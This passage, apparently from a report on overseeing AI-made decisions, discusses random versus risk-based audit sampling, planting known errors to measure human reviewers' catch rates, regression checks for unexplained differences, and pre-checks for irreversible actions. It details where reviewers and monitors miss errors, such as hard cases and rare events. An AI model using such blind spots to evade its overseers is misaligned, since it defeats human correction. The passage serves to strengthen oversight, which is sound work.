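Auditors should look harder at risky cases but keep some of the sample random, because otherwise they won't learn about errors in cases that seemed safe. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. When reviewers looked only at cases that AI had flagged, 17 jurisdictions reached the target if the AI flagged 60% of detectable errors, and 21 if it flagged all of them. When staff also gave unflagged cases an ordinary review, those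 numbers rose to 25 and 27, and the result depended less on how many errors the AI flagged.

Auditing can be dull work. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month study of eight university tutors who reviewed students' conversations with an AI learning assistant. The tutors found the task repetitive and couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything. A filter for choosing conversations helped them focus their effort, but they remained unsure of their impact. An organisation could at least tell auditors which rules or software it changed because of their findings.

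### Planted errors

A random sample mainly measures how often the system is wrong. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends measuring how often reviewers catch errors by planting known bad outputs among the requests they review. The software must block any planted request that a reviewer approves, so that the test does no damage.

If reviewers catch 12 of 40 wrong account numbers, their catch rate is about 30%, and the company should use that in the attention rule instead of an optimistic guess of 80%. It can also plant errors in several variables and compare the catch rates. Reviewers might catch 90% of wrong names but 10% of wrong dates, and an overall catch rate would hide that difference.

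Planted errors can also make people more alert. In a field experiment with 290 people, Epping and colleagues kept the share of cancerous cells in the unlabelled images at 20%, but varied the share in the practice images, on which people received feedback. Raising that share from 20% to 50% led people to miss fewer cancerous cells but give more false alarms. For approvals, this would mean that people stop more real errors but also refuse more legitimate requests.

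The same effect can make a test misleading. If half of the test requests are bad, as in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, reviewers will probably catch more than they would in ordinary work, where bad requests are rare. Timing matters too. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people caught 12 of 24 hidden defects immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but a company that tests its reviewers once a year, on a day they know about, will learn little about how they perform the rest of the year.

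Planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article about AI systems that write and test software, Ghanem (2026) proposes dividing a checker's miss rate on a system's own errors by its miss rate on errors from elsewhere. A ratio above 1 means the checker tends to fail where the system does.

Suppose half of all cases are easy and half are hard. The software is wrong in 2% of the easy cases and 28% of the hard ones, or 15% overall. The reviewer misses 5% of errors in easy cases and 35% in hard ones. If the company spreads planted errors evenly across the cases, the reviewer misses 20% of them. But most real errors are in hard cases, so the reviewer misses 33% of real errors, and Ghanem's ratio is 1.65. The gain from checking the location in the earlier example would then be about 10 instead of 12. Planting copies of real past errors would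 give a more realistic catch rate, though it would still leave out errors no one has found.

### Looking for unexplained differences

Some errors, like those in the personal-loan prices, show up only across thousands of cases. A *regression* can reveal them by estimating how much each factor contributes to the price while holding the others constant.

An auditor could model the interest rate as depending on the borrower's credit score, the loan's size and length, and the version of the software that set it. If version B sets rates 0.3 percentage points higher than version A for otherwise similar loans, someone needs to find out why. The auditor could test the effect of the borrower's sex, the branch office or the loan officer in the same way, and could model outcomes such as refusals or late deliveries instead of prices.

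This takes a lot of data. Suppose rates vary by about 1 percentage point for reasons the model doesn't explain. With 100 borrowers in each of two groups, chance alone could easily produce a gap of nearly 0.3 points, but with 5,000 in each, chance would rarely produce a gap above 0.04 points.

A gap may have an innocent explanation that isn't in the data, as the dispute over mortgage points showed. Finding no gap doesn't rule out a faulty risk score, as with the Apple Card. A regression is therefore most useful for choosing which files auditors open.

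### When the harm can't be undone

If an audit finds that a lender overcharged Ben by €1,023, the lender can refund him, but finding out after a strike that the target had left home can't undo the deaths of the neighbours.

Audits also start preventing errors only after a delay. Suppose a system makes 500 decisions a week, 10% of them wrong, and an auditor checks 20 every Friday. The auditor will probably discover the problem in the first week, but by then about 50 wrong decisions will have taken effect. An audit may catch rare disasters far too late. If one decision in 10,000 is catastrophic, a sample of 20 has a 0.2% chance of including one.

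Irreversible actions therefore need checks before they take effect. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to assess agents while they work, because agents' mistakes can be irreversible and reviewing outputs doesn't reliably catch them. An organisation can also make some actions reversible for a while, for example by holding an email for ten minutes or moving deleted files to a folder the agent can't empty.

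An organisation can also audit a system before it takes an irreversible action, by running it on old cases or holding its first 20 decisions until someone has checked them all. If all 20 are good, that might justify letting an agent send the next hundred emails. It would not justify leaving the location of the next strike unchecked, because the true error rate could still be more than one in ten.
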